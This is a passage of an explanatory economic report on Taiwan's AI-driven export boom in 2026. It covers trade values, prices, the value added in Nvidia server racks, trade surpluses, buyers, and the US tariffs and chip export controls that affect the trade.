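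Average values per unit are even less reliable. Taiwan's government also publishes an index of them, *Trade index* (2014), which it updates each January. The index groups machinery with electrical equipment, so chips and servers are in the same class as machine tools. If customers switch from ordinary servers to AI racks, the average value rises even if no seller raises prices. Hong Kong's figures for goods from Taiwan can be distorted in the same way, and some of the 9.1 percent rise may reflect a shift towards more advanced chips.

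The official export price index does not seem to count every improvement in quality as inflation. Trading Economics put the index at 129.35 in April 2026, below its peak of 144.75 in January 1998, even though the electronics Taiwan sells have improved enormously since then. This is only weak evidence, because exchange rates and changes in the mix of goods also affect the comparison. If the index does count some of the improvement in servers as higher prices, the true price rise was smaller than 14 percent and volume grew by more than 26 percent.

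### Growth in Taiwan dollars

Exports also grew faster in Taiwan dollars than in US dollars in recent months, because the Taiwan dollar had weakened. In October it was worth 4.94 percent less against the US dollar than a year earlier, according to 黃, so each US dollar of exports brought in about 5.2 percent more Taiwan dollars. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Producer Prices Jump 19.66% as Central Bank Confirms Intervention* (2026) reported that the currency lost 1.93 percent in October alone.

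The export price index rose 23.05 percent in US dollars in August but 30.64 percent in Taiwan dollars. In October it rose 26.38 and 32.94 percent. Comparing the two rises gives the change in the exchange rate, which can be used to convert growth in export value from US dollars to Taiwan dollars. August's growth goes from 41.0 percent to about 50 percent, and October's from 58.9 percent to about 67 percent. The same calculation with import prices puts September's export growth at about 68 percent in Taiwan dollars, compared with 60.9 percent in US dollars.

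Volume growth is the same in either currency, 14.6 percent in August, because the exchange rate raises the value and the price by the same proportion. The August gap can't be applied to the eight-month total, because each month's effect depends on the exchange rate a year before.

TSMC's August revenue grew 53.3 percent in Taiwan dollars, but only about 44 percent in US dollars at the August exchange rates. That is well below the 58 percent growth in component exports, and the gap strengthens the case that other chipmakers and the memory trade supplied a good part of the export growth.

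## How is an AI server made, and how much of its value stays in Taiwan?

TSMC makes the main chips in an AI server, but many other companies, in Taiwan and abroad, contribute parts and work to the finished machine. One example is the Vera Rubin NVL72, the newest rack from the American chip designer Nvidia. According to Nvidia, it holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the AI calculations, and 36 central processing units (CPUs), which run the system and feed it data. Other chips link the processors to each other and to neighbouring racks.

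Each rack has 18 trays, each holding four GPUs and two CPUs. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* put the rack's first shipments in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the Nvidia racks Taiwan exported from January to August were therefore from the previous generation, Grace Blackwell, which is made in the same steps.

### From chip design to finished rack

Nvidia designs the processors, mostly in the United States, and has no chip factories. TSMC makes most of its chips, and Nvidia has overtaken Apple as TSMC's largest customer, according to the Lowy Institute's *Taiwan's two-speed AI economy*. TSMC also makes chips for companies that want to compete with Nvidia or depend on it less. If Nvidia lost business to them, it would lose the profit from design, but TSMC would keep much of the manufacturing.

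TSMC builds the chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon. It prints the circuits in many layers, using light to mark out each pattern, and the work takes months. A flaw in one layer can ruin a chip, so the cost of each working chip depends largely on the yield, the share of chips that work. Business Sweden's *Taiwan’s Leadership in the Global AI Supply Chain Stays Firm* puts Taiwan's share of advanced chip manufacturing above 90 percent. TSMC makes nearly all of those chips.

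A processor then needs memory close beside it, because fetching data from further away would slow it down. Memory makers, chiefly SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, stack memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC mounts these stacks next to the processor on a thin layer of very fine wiring, and fixes the assembly to a base that connects it to a circuit board. Taiwan's central bank (2026) reports in *當前台灣產業發展之探討* that Taiwan leads the world by output in both contract chipmaking and chip packaging and testing. But packaging also adds a large foreign cost, because the memory is mostly Korean.

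Manufacturers next solder the packaged processors onto boards, along with power regulators and thousands of smaller parts. The rack also needs network switches, power supplies and a liquid cooling system. Wise Research's *The Force Driving AI Servers* (2026) argues that Taiwan's main advantage is having leading makers of nearly every key server component within a very small area. Some of these makers come from older industries. The central bank mentions metalworking firms that now make cooling parts and cabinets, and electrical-equipment makers that supply power systems for data centres.

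The main contract manufacturers that assemble servers, switches and rack components are Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Inventec and Pegatron, according to t.media. They fit the boards into servers, install the servers in the rack, connect the power, network and cooling, and test the system before shipping it. The industry calls board production L6, a complete server L10 and a finished rack L11.

Business Sweden also credits Taiwan with over 90 percent of the world's AI servers and about 80 percent of all servers. These shares only make sense if they include servers that Taiwanese companies make abroad, where they do most of their production.

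Assembly brings in a lot of revenue but little profit. According to 3DTested's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*, server makers struggle to keep a 10 percent margin on systems that cost millions of dollars. Nvidia is also taking over more of the work by supplying more complete systems. The trays that hold the processors make up about 90 percent of a system's cost, according to a Tom's Hardware estimate cited in Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*. If Nvidia delivers the trays ready-made, the contract manufacturer has little left to add.

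### Why so much of the work is in Taiwan

The central bank traces Taiwan's position to a government decision in 1974 to enter the chip industry. In 1976 a state research institute licensed technology from the American company RCA, and later passed what it learned to new local companies, including TSMC. In 1980 the government opened a science park in Hsinchu that put researchers, factories and equipment suppliers next to each other. In 1997 an international agreement abolished tariffs on most electronics, so companies could export from Taiwan without building factories in their customers' countries.

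TSMC's business model also helped. It makes chips only to other companies' designs and promises not to compete with its customers, so rival designers can trust it with their plans. The bank also credits disciplined engineers, who fix yield problems faster than foreign competitors do, and steady investment. Taiwan's makers of electronic components spent 8.95 percent of sales on research and development in 2024, up from 5.59 percent in 2017.

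Explaining a success after the fact is easy, and a government institution has reason to credit government policy, but the argument about closeness can be checked. If engineers and suppliers need to meet often to get a new product working, the steps that depend most on those meetings should stay in Taiwan while routine ones move away, which is roughly what has happened.

### What has moved abroad

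In September 2026, Lin Bo-chi, an analyst at the Market Intelligence & Consulting Institute (MIC) in Taipei, said he expects GPU boards, the design of new servers and the first prototypes to stay in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan to keep high-value server work despite overseas shifts*, 2026). Server assembly and rack integration are more likely to happen abroad, and Taiwanese manufacturers are adding capacity in the United States, Mexico and South-East Asia.

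One reason for the shift is that customers want American-made equipment, partly because of tariffs. Another is that Taiwan has little demand for computing capacity, so companies have to ship nearly every rack abroad. Lin asked why a company that must ship a rack overseas would "not just assemble it overseas". He also expects more of the board production to leave Taiwan over time, as factories in Vietnam, Thailand and Mexico become cheaper and more capable.

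TSMC also has factories in the United States and Japan. The central bank regards these plants as an extension of Taiwan's industry and says TSMC keeps its most advanced technology in Taiwan. It contrasts them with the earlier period when companies moved electronics assembly to China to save on labour.

Assembly has left Taiwan before and could presumably leave again. ICT products fell from 24.8 percent of Taiwan's exports in 2001 to 10.6 percent in 2018 because Taiwanese companies took orders at home and filled them from factories in China. Assembly has since come back, and the share was 44.9 percent in the first five months of 2026.

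For now, market growth offsets Taiwan's loss of share in assembly. MIC expects AI server shipments to rise 17.8 percent in 2027, to 5.4 million units. At that rate, Taiwan's share could fall by about 15 percent, for example from 40 percent to 34 percent, without reducing the number of servers it assembles.

### How much the trade surplus grew

Imports grew 40.4 percent over the eight months, and they give one indication of how much of the export money leaves Taiwan. The table's levels for a year earlier are calculated from the published growth rates.

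| January to August (US$ billion) | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports | 398.3 | 574.3 | 176.0 |
| Imports | 311.6 | 437.4 | 125.9 |
| Surplus | 86.7 | 136.9 | 50.2 |

For each extra dollar of exports, imports rose by about 72 cents and the surplus by about 28 cents.

The figure varied a lot over the year. The next table uses the surpluses reported in *Taiwan Trade Surplus at 10-Month High* and *Taiwan Posts Smallest Trade Surplus in a Year* (both Coloma, 2026), with October's from EconoTimes.

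| 2026 | Increase in exports on a year earlier (US$ billion) | Increase in surplus (US$ billion) | Surplus per extra export dollar (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May | 111.9 | 41.6 | 37 |
| June | 21.5 | 0.1 | under 1 |
| July | 18.6 | 2.8 | 15 |
| August | 24.0 | 5.5 | 23 |
| September | 33.0 | 11.3 | 34 |
| October | 35.9 | 6.3 | 18 |

In June, exports were US$21.5 billion higher than a year earlier, but the trade surplus hardly changed. Timing explains some of this, because manufacturers buy parts before they ship the servers that contain them. Some of the parts imported in June probably went into servers that left Taiwan in later months. But timing can't explain all of it, because over June to October as a whole, the surplus grew by only about 20 cents for each extra dollar of exports. Taiwan was keeping a smaller share of each extra dollar than it had in the spring, most likely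 because imported memory had become more expensive.

News reports disagreed about August's surplus of US$22.3 billion. Coloma called it the largest since October 2025, while the Taipei Times called it a record. A revision to the October 2025 figure may explain the difference. The October 2026 surplus was US$27.88 billion, 29.4 percent more than a year earlier, which implies about US$21.5 billion for October 2025, less than August's figure. August's surplus was therefore probably smaller than the figure first published for October 2025 but larger than the revised one. The surpluses in September and October 2026 were larger than both.

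### Why the surplus is not what Taiwan earned

The 28 cents is not Taiwan's value added, which is what its own workers and companies contributed to the goods, because many imports are unrelated to the exports of the same months.

Taiwan imported US$40.84 billion of materials for farming and industry in August, 68 percent of all imports, according to ministry figures reported by 卡優新聞網. Imports of capital equipment, such as chipmaking machines, came to US$13.06 billion, and consumer goods to US$5.57 billion. A machine that TSMC imports in August may make chips for many years, but it reduces that month's trade surplus by its full price. Imports of chipmaking equipment rose 34.9 percent in September, according to 黃, so companies were still expanding.

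Imports of materials alone, leaving out capital equipment and consumer goods, rose by US$12.94 billion in August, while exports rose by US$23.97 billion. On that basis Taiwan kept 46 cents of each extra export dollar, twice the 23 cents in the table. Both shares are approximate. The increase in materials includes US$1.69 billion of minerals, largely fuel, some of which drivers and power stations in Taiwan burned. The excluded consumer goods include storage drives that can end up in servers.

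### Memory, and chips that cross the border twice

Electronic components were the largest part of the rise in imports. Component imports grew by US$8.25 billion, or 62.6 percent, in August, which implies that Taiwan bought about US$21 billion worth that month. It exported US$32.2 billion worth of components. Taiwan is the world's leading maker of advanced processors, but it has to buy much of the memory used with them.

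That memory has become very expensive. 박 (2026), in *반도체 수출 259% 폭증…10월 ICT 수출 703억 달러 '역대 최대'*, cites South Korean government prices for two standard products. An 8-gigabit chip of DRAM, the working memory in a computer, cost US$27.50 in October, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. A 128-gigabit chip of NAND flash, which stores data in drives, cost US$30.60, seven times as much as a year earlier. South Korea's chip exports grew 259.4 percent that month to US$56.44 billion, and Xinhua's *S. Korea's October exports nearly double on semiconductor surge* (2026) attributes the rise to AI investment that had pushed up memory prices. Since both prices rose faster than exports, South Korea may have shipped little more memory than before, but its customers, including Taiwan's server makers, paid far more for it.

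Taiwan's imports from South Korea were 81.4 percent higher in June than a year earlier and 47.7 percent higher in August, according to two reports by Coloma (2026), including *Taiwan Imports Jump in August*. By August, Taiwan's memory chip deficit with South Korea for the year equaled 29 percent of its total trade surplus.

Imports of ICT products grew even faster than imports of components in June and August, by 140.4 percent and 108.6 percent, but by only 18.8 percent in July. Memory is again part of the reason. The central bank notes that South Korea's ICT exports are mainly memory modules, small boards with memory chips already attached. Customs counts these modules as ICT products, along with solid-state drives.

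The rest probably includes boards and half-built servers from Taiwanese companies' own factories abroad. Imports from South-East Asia rose 77.6 percent in August and those from China and Hong Kong rose 60.2 percent, both faster than imports from South Korea. These totals cover every kind of product, so they are weak evidence at best.

When companies divide production between countries, a chip can leave Taiwan more than once. Suppose TSMC makes a processor that sells for US$50,000, and its owner sends it to Malaysia. A factory there mounts it on a board, adding US$10,000 of work and parts, and sends the board back to Taiwan. A contract manufacturer then puts the board in a server, adding another US$15,000, and ships the server to Texas.

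- Taiwan's exports are US$50,000 for the chip plus US$75,000 for the server, or US$125,000 in total.
- Its imports are US$60,000 for the board.
- The difference is US$65,000, which is the price of the server less the work done in Malaysia.

Customs has counted the chip as an export twice, although the buyer in Texas received one server for US$75,000. The trade surplus is still correct because the round trip adds the same amount to exports and imports. Growth in these round trips would therefore raise the 44.2 percent figure without raising Taiwan's income. No published figure separates them from other trade.

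The same double counting happens between countries. South Korea's exports include the memory chips it sends to Taiwan, and Taiwan's exports include those chips again when they leave inside servers. Adding the two countries' exports together would overstate how much AI hardware they had produced.

### Value added in chips and in servers

The best official figures come from the central bank's report. It divides each industry's value added by its output, where value added is output less everything the industry buys from others to make it:

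value-added share = (output − purchased inputs) ÷ output

The share for electronic components rose from 44.6 percent in 2017 to 51.4 percent in 2024. For the industry that includes servers (computers, electronic and optical products), it rose from 25.7 percent to 39.3 percent.

By these figures, a dollar of chip production is worth more to Taiwan than a dollar of server production, as one would expect, since server makers buy most of their parts. The figures are an imperfect guide to exports. A server maker's purchased inputs include chips and cooling parts from other Taiwanese companies, so the share leaves out some income that stays in Taiwan. But the share may also be too high for AI servers, because the computer industry includes measuring instruments and network equipment, which may well earn more per dollar of sales, and because the 2024 figures predate the worst of the rise in memory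 prices.

### A worked example

The investment bank Morgan Stanley has estimated what a large cloud company pays for a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* gives the total and the cost of the memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485 percent* gives Nvidia's processor prices, US$55,000 for each GPU and US$5,000 for each CPU. The last line before the total is the remainder after subtracting the other lines.

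| Part of the rack | Price (US$ million) | Share (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 72 GPUs | 3.96 | 51 |
| 36 CPUs | 0.18 | 2 |
| Memory | 2.00 | 26 |
| Everything else, including assembly | 1.66 | 21 |
| Total | 7.80 | 100 |

If a Taiwanese manufacturer assembles this rack in Taiwan and exports it, its customs value is roughly US$7.8 million. More than half of that goes to Nvidia for the processors, and about a quarter goes to memory makers, most of them Korean.

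How much reaches Taiwan depends on two shares that the companies don't publish, so this example uses assumed values. The first assumption is that Nvidia pays a fifth of its processor price, or US$0.83 million, to TSMC and other Taiwanese chip companies. The second is that Taiwanese companies supply three-quarters of "everything else", or US$1.25 million, and the rest goes to foreign suppliers and to Nvidia for its network chips. Taiwanese companies would then receive US$2.07 million, or 27 percent of the price.

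They also spend some of it on foreign chemicals, machines and parts. Applying the central bank's shares, 51.4 percent to the chip work and 39.3 percent to the rest, leaves US$0.92 million, or 12 percent of the price. That is too low, because some of the purchased inputs are Taiwanese. So on these assumptions, Taiwan keeps 12 to 27 percent of the rack's value. If Nvidia passed on only a tenth of its price, the range would be 9 to 21 percent.

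Estimates of the rack's price also vary. The bank Bernstein puts it at US$9.1 million because of higher memory prices, according to Wccftech, while 3DTested reports quotes of US$5 million to US$7 million. Morgan Stanley expects about US$6.7 million if the cloud company buys the memory modules itself, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Rack Priced at $7.8 Million, Double That of Blackwell!* (2026). The table may also include HBM twice, because Wccftech includes it in the memory bill and Nvidia's GPU price may already cover it. If so, the amount left for everything else would be larger, and so would Taiwan's share.

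Morgan Stanley puts the price of the previous generation's rack, the GB300, at about US$4 million, of which memory was 9 percent. Its successor costs about US$3.8 million more, and memory accounts for US$1.6 million of that increase. Taiwan's exports rise by the full US$3.8 million for each rack, but two-fifths of the increase goes to memory suppliers.

Taiwanese parts makers also gained. According to Wallstreetcn, the cost of the circuit boards in each rack rose 233 percent, and the cost of the bases under the chips rose 82 percent.

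The trade surplus can also overstate what Taiwan earns from servers, whereas imports of factory equipment and fuel make it understate those earnings. Customs counts a good as an import only if it enters Taiwan. If TSMC makes the processors in Taiwan and Nvidia sells them to a manufacturer there, Nvidia's profit is part of the export price but doesn't appear among the imports. For this rack, customs would record about US$2.4 million of imported memory and parts and US$7.8 million of exports. The resulting surplus of US$5.4 million is more than twice the most that Taiwan could have earned on the assumptions above. National accounts avoid this problem by recording changes of ownership, so the purchase from Nvidia counts as an import.

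### How much of the export growth Taiwan kept

Over the eight months, exports of the two technology categories grew by about US$165 billion. Components accounted for roughly US$67 billion of that growth and ICT products for US$98 billion.

Taiwan kept 51.4 percent of the growth in components, or about US$34 billion. Its share of the growth in ICT products is harder to judge. Taiwan kept US$39 billion at the industry's average share of 39.3 percent, but only US$12 billion if all the growth came from racks like the one in the example, at the lowest share of 12 percent. In total, Taiwan kept US$46 billion to US$73 billion, or 28 to 44 cents of each extra dollar of technology exports.

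The bottom of that range is probably too low. ICT exports include many products besides Nvidia racks, the 12 percent figure excludes local suppliers, and for most of the period memory was a smaller part of the racks Taiwan shipped. About 35 to 40 cents seems reasonable, though this estimate relies on 2024 shares and guesses about what Nvidia pays its suppliers.

Moving assembly abroad would therefore reduce Taiwan's exports by more than it reduced Taiwan's income. If a manufacturer built the same rack in Mexico, South Korean memory modules could go there directly, and Taiwan would export only boards and parts. Its exports would fall by the price of the modules as well as the assembly work, but it would lose only the income from assembly, the part of the chain with the thinnest margins.

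## Who buys the goods, and how do US trade rules affect the sales?

何 reports that the United States took 31.7 percent of Taiwan's exports from January to October 2026, its highest share in 36 years. The share of mainland China and Hong Kong fell to 23.8 percent, the lowest in 27 years. Those shares were worth about US$240 billion and US$180 billion.

The table shows October's exports by destination. The values and named growth rates come from the ministry, and the other figures are calculated from them. South-East Asia here means the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

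| October 2026 | Exports (US$ billion) | Year on year (percent) | Increase (US$ billion) | Share of total increase (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32.93 | 55.9 | 11.8 | 32.9 |
| Mainland China and Hong Kong | 20.44 | 42.9 | 6.1 | 17.1 |
| South-East Asia | 18.46 | 83.8 | 8.4 | 23.5 |
| Everywhere else | 24.93 | 62 | 9.5 | 26.5 |
| Total | 96.76 | 58.9 | 35.9 | 100 |

Sales to China and Hong Kong are still growing quickly. Their share fell because sales to other places grew faster.

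Tsai attributed the shift to AI demand and to companies rearranging their supply chains amid trade tension between the United States and China. The supply chain changes make the shift in customers look larger than it is. When Taiwanese companies assembled most of their computers in China, Taiwan exported the chips to China, and the finished machine counted as a Chinese export to the United States. A server assembled in Taiwan and shipped straight to the United States raises the US share of Taiwan's exports, even though the American buyer may be the same.

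### Why growth in sales to the United States swings so widely

Exports to the United States grew 20.7 percent in August and 106.2 percent in September. The next table shows why the two rates differ so much. It uses Coloma's growth rates and shares for July and August, 黃's September value, and the January figures from *Taiwan Trade Surplus at 5-Month Low* (Coloma, 2026).

| 2026 | Exports to the United States (US$ billion) | Year on year (percent) | Same month of 2025, implied (US$ billion) |
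|---|---|---|---|
| January | 21.3 | 151.8 | 8.5 |
| July | 23.3 | 25.2 | 18.6 |
| August | 23.6 | 20.7 | 19.6 |
| September | 27.5 | 106.2 | 13.3 |
| October | 32.9 | 55.9 | 21.1 |

Sales to the United States rose by 16 percent from August to September 2026, whereas they had fallen by about a third between the same months of 2025. If sales in September 2025 had matched those in August 2025, year-on-year growth in September 2026 would have been about 40 percent instead of 106 percent.

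AI servers make monthly export figures uneven because each one is so expensive. Morgan Stanley estimates that a GB300 rack costs US$4 million, so 1,000 racks would be worth US$4 billion, slightly more than the rise in sales to the United States between August and September. A few late deliveries at the end of a month can therefore change the year-on-year growth rates for that month and the next, and those for the same two months a year later, when the shifted figures become the basis for comparison.

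Quarterly figures are steadier. Exports to the United States grew about 44 percent in the third quarter, close to the 44.6 percent growth 黃 reports for total exports. The US share was about 30 percent in the third quarter of both 2025 and 2026. Much of the rise in the share came earlier in 2026. In January, the share was 32.4 percent, up from about 22 percent in January 2025.

### The buyers and how they order

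Published customs figures show the country a shipment goes to, but not the customer. The biggest final buyers of AI servers are American cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Smaller companies known as neoclouds, which specialise in renting out AI computing power, also buy them. Early in 2026, Taipei Times reported that Pegatron aimed to increase its AI server revenue more than tenfold during the year, with orders from both neoclouds and large cloud companies. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies like these, so their demand reaches Taiwan through those companies' orders.

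US import data give some idea of how much these customers buy. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that the United States imported US$143.2 billion of computer processing units, a class that includes servers, in the first half of 2026. Taiwan's exports of all goods to the United States were about US$133 billion in the same period. Other countries therefore almost certainly supplied some of the machines, and probably a good many, because Taiwan's total also includes separate chips, machinery and everything else it sells there. Mexico, where Taiwanese manufacturers have server factories, is a likely source.

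An order takes several steps to become a Taiwanese export:

1. A cloud company sets its capital budget, the money for assets it will use for years. This also pays for land, buildings and power equipment, so only part of it goes to makers of computers.
2. The company decides which processors it wants. It can choose Nvidia's or design its own and have TSMC make them. Chipmaking takes months, so customers have to commit early.
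3. It orders servers from a contract manufacturer, or from a brand that passes the work to one. If that firm is in Taiwan, this counts as an export order.
4. The manufacturer builds the machines, which become Taiwanese exports only if they ship from Taiwan.

A rise in cloud companies' budgets can take months to appear in Taiwan's export figures, and part of it never does. Taiwanese firms took US$743.73 billion of export orders in 2025, according to Taipei Times. That was about US$100 billion more than Taiwan exported, partly because factories abroad fill many of the orders. Orders have since grown much faster. They rose 71.4 percent in August 2026 to US$102.96 billion, 黃 reports, the first monthly total above US$100 billion.

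In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that Taiwan's exporters already had many of their orders for the first half of 2027. The finance ministry expected cloud companies to keep investing more in AI infrastructure.

### Why South-East Asia buys so much more

Exports to South-East Asia grew 93.4 percent in September, to a record US$18.88 billion, and 83.8 percent in October. Exports to the region and the United States together accounted for about 70 percent of the total increase in September. But the final customers for goods shipped to South-East Asia are often elsewhere.

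Taiwan's exports to South-East Asia have grown partly because Taiwanese companies send chips and parts to factories there for assembly. Taiwan's imports from the region have grown nearly as fast, as one would expect if companies were splitting production between the two.

New data centres are another. A server installed in Malaysia has reached its final destination, even if an American company owns it and its users are elsewhere. The US government considers the region's data centres important enough to have written new export rules for them in November 2026.

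Re-export to China is the hardest part to measure. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions in which sellers allegedly used companies that appeared legitimate to move Nvidia equipment through South-East Asia. In one case, the shipping papers listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and looked valid when the goods left the United States. In another, prosecutors allege that a buyer showed inspectors dummy servers after sending the real ones to China. The compliance team of Super Micro, an American server maker, recorded 2,107 servers in that case in August 2025.

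The known smuggling cases are far too small to explain the growth in Taiwan's exports to South-East Asia. Even at an assumed US$1 million each, 2,107 servers would be worth US$2.1 billion, compared with US$37 billion of Taiwanese exports to the region in September and October alone. Some of the smuggled goods also left from the United States, so they wouldn't appear in those exports. But prosecutors may have missed some smuggling, and many goods are legally re-exported through Singapore. Assembly and data centres probably explain most of the rise, but the published figures don't separate them.

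### The agreement with the United States

In 2025 the United States charged a "reciprocal" tariff of 20 percent on many Taiwanese goods. On 15 January 2026 the two sides announced a deal to cut it to 15 percent and give relief from chip tariffs to chipmakers that expanded in the United States. In return, Taiwanese companies would invest US$250 billion there, including in new TSMC factories in Arizona. That sum is slightly more than the value of Taiwan's exports to the United States in the first ten months of 2026.

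According to 東森美洲電視's *快訊／美公布14國301調查！台灣獲最低「15%不疊加」* (2026), Taiwan and the United States signed the deal in two parts, a memorandum on investment in January and an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in February. Later in February, the US Supreme Court ruled that the reciprocal tariffs had no valid legal basis. This removed the tariff that the trade agreement was meant to reduce, but Taiwan's government says the ruling did not affect the memorandum.

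The US government has been rebuilding its tariffs under other laws since then:

- It first charged a temporary 10 percent on imports from all countries, on top of normal duties. That expired in July.
- On 24 July it replaced this with a 10 percent duty on certain Taiwanese goods, part of a measure that Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026) says covered 60 economies. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows tariffs in response to foreign practices that the United States considers unfair. In this case the complaint was that countries allowed imports made with forced labour.
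- On 25 November the Office of the US Trade Representative, or USTR (2026), ruled that manufacturing practices in 14 economies were unreasonable because they led to excess capacity. It proposed a tariff of up to 15 percent for Taiwan.

The duty in force on the affected goods is 10 percent, including the normal duty, which is lower than the 15 percent in the agreement. A product with a normal duty of 4 percent is charged 10 percent in total, whereas the temporary tariff would have brought the total to 14 percent. More than 2,200 products are exempt.

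The 15 percent proposal would work the same way. The US government is taking comments until 5 January 2027 and will begin hearings on 25 January. 郭 (2026), in *美301產能調查出爐 對台關稅適用15%不疊加*, reports that Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, expects a final rate early in 2027. The proposal also includes a 25 percent rate in case the US trade representative is not satisfied with Taiwan's commitments. Taiwan's government says it is sure both sides will keep to 15 percent.

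*美301調查出爐！對台稅率最高15% 貿易代表署列台灣｢不合理行為及政策｣* (張, 2026) reports that the US trade representative's complaints include Taiwan's repeated use of state plans to support manufacturing, especially the high-tech manufacturing behind the export boom. But the proposed exemptions include semiconductor products. The tariff would mostly affect traditional industries and farming, which supply a little over 20 percent of Taiwan's exports to the United States.

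### How the United States taxes chips and servers

Chips and ICT products make up more than 70 percent of Taiwan's sales to the United States, 東森美洲電視 reports. Their tariff treatment depends mainly on a different law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court's ruling left Section 232 tariffs in place.

President Trump used Section 232 on 14 January 2026 to put a 25 percent tariff on a small group of advanced chips and the equipment that contains them. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* (2026) names two of the chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The tariff covers three customs codes for data-processing machines and their parts, but applies only if the processors fall within set limits for performance and memory speed, which excludes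 laptops (Stan, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, 2026).

The tariff also has seven exceptions, and the most important to Taiwan covers equipment going to American data centres. Without it, a 25 percent duty on a US$7.8 million rack would cost the importer US$1.95 million. The duty on all US$143.2 billion of the processing units that entered the United States in the first half of the year would be about US$36 billion, although the tariff would not have applied to some of those machines because they fell outside its performance limits.

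The exception may not last. The US Commerce Department was due to report on it by 1 July but had not published its findings by late August, according to Stan. The January order also allows for wider tariffs on chips and products that contain them, which could include complete servers. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said companies producing in the United States would pay no chip duties and others should expect to pay them, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). The US government had not announced the wider tariffs by 26 November. Taiwan's government says the January memorandum already secures the most favourable treatment if the tariffs are imposed.

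| Taiwanese goods entering the United States | Position in late November 2026 | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional industrial and farm goods | 10 percent, including normal duty, with more than 2,200 products exempt | Up to 15 percent in 2027, with 25 percent as the fallback |
| AI equipment covered by the chip tariff, for US data centres | Exempt from the 25 percent chip tariff | The US government could end the exemption |
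| The same equipment for a use with no exception | 25 percent | Wider chip tariffs |
| Other chips and servers | No chip tariff | Wider chip tariffs, with preferential terms for Taiwan |

### Did buyers rush to beat the tariffs?

In early 2025, some American buyers rushed purchases to avoid tariffs, which helped to raise February's exports. There is much less sign of this in 2026. Such a rush should have made exports to the United States grow faster than exports to other places, but both grew about 48 percent from July to October, while the data-centre exception was in doubt.

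AI equipment had also escaped most of the earlier tariffs. Huang Wei-jie, the economic affairs ministry's statistics director, told reporters in January that tariff uncertainty had hurt the world economy in 2025 but largely spared the AI supply chain. Traditional industries suffered instead.

Uneven server deliveries explain the low figure for September 2025 better than a slump after a rush to beat the tariff. Exports to the United States fell from US$19.6 billion to US$13.3 billion that month, after the 20 percent tariff began in August, but they recovered to US$21.1 billion in October with the tariff still in force.

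Taiwan's sales to the United States rose 151.8 percent in January 2026, from a low base of US$8.5 billion a year earlier. Coloma linked the rise to the new trade agreement, but the low base explains much more of it. The agreement seems unlikely to have caused the rise because the two governments announced it halfway through the month, too late for anyone to order, build and ship a server in response, and the tariff it cut hardly affected servers.

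Customers worried about tariffs may still have ordered more from every country early, and rising memory prices gave them another reason to do so. But the tariffs do not seem to have had much effect on the timing of Taiwan's AI exports.

### Which AI hardware may not go to China

US export rules restrict chips by performance, classing the most powerful AI chips as 3A090 and computers that contain them as 4A090. Exporters need a US licence to send either to China, Hong Kong, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. They also need one to supply a company headquartered in any of these places, even if the goods are going to a third country.

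These rules apply to goods made in Taiwan because they cover foreign products that depend on American technology. TSMC uses American equipment and software, and Nvidia's designs are American. A Taiwanese manufacturer that ships an Nvidia server from Taiwan to Shanghai without a licence therefore breaks US law, even though the server never enters the United States.

Taiwan has its own export controls, which require a government permit for goods it classes as strategic high-tech commodities. In 2025, it added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to the list of buyers subject to these controls. In August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 processors had entered China, according to EconoTimes.

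China can still buy many other chips from Taiwan, including most of those used in phones, cars and ordinary computers. Sales to China and Hong Kong were therefore able to grow by 42.9 percent in October despite the controls. Higher prices probably explain some of that growth too.

The United States tightened the rules on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes three changes that matter for Taiwan.

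First, exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Sales to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them. An exporter can therefore supply an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but needs one to sell the same servers to a Malaysian company. Singapore's government responded that it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026).

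The second change covers rented computing power. Chinese companies could not buy the restricted chips freely, but they could use them over the internet in someone else's data centre. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will give Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, would reach it. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. Systems that recommend products or posts on commercial websites are exempt.

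The third affects TSMC and the companies that package its chips. They must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer, or its parent company, is in a country to which exports need a licence.

Taiwan's export figures do not yet reflect these changes, because the latest are for October. Even the November figure will cover less than two weeks under the new rules, and the rules make some allowance for goods already in transit.

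### The Nvidia inquiry

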